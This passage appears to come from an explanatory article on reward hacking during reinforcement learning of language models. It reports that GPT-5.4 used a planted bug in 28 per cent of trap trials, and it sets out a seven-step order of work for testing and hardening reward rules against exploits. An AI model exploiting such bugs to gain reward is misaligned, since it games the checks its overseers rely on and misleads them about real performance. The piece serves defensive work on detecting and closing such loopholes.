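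A model's behaviour on one trap is a poor guide to its behaviour on another. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but used the planted bug in 28 per cent of trials. A model may also open a file merely to explore, so a flag does not prove intent to cheat. Roth and colleagues used the games only for evaluation and left their use in training to future work. If a trap still gave its reward during training, the policy would learn to exploit it, so a designer would do better to run such games as a separate test on saved checkpoints.

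### An order of work

These studies suggest the following sequence for a new reward rule.

1. Run the checker on answers known to be right and on corrupted versions of them, and count how many it could read. This misses any kind of error that nobody thought to generate.
2. Take saved rollouts, make one harmful change at a time and record the change in reward, with an upper bound wherever no attack succeeds. Exploits that need several changes at once, or that no saved rollout resembles, will escape this test.
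3. Add one rule at a time, then repeat every earlier attack and rescore honest work. The result is only as good as the sample of honest work, which may leave out valid but unusual solutions.
4. For each loophole that remains, estimate how often the starting policy produces it and how often it pays, and close the most exposed first. A low figure can change once training has altered the policy.
5. During training, log every rollout with each component of its reward, as Verma advises, so that new questions can be put to old runs. Repeat the edits on fresh rollouts and compare the reward with a held-out measure. An exploit that also raises the held-out measure will go unnoticed.
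6. Apply the most reliable check available to a selection of high-scoring rollouts, as Li and colleagues did with a limited budget, or train an auditor for the purpose. Rare hacks can fall outside the selection, and a learned auditor may not recognise an unfamiliar one.
7. When a hack appears, repair the rule and return to the second step, using a stronger attacker if one is available. An attacker that finds nothing may simply be too weak.
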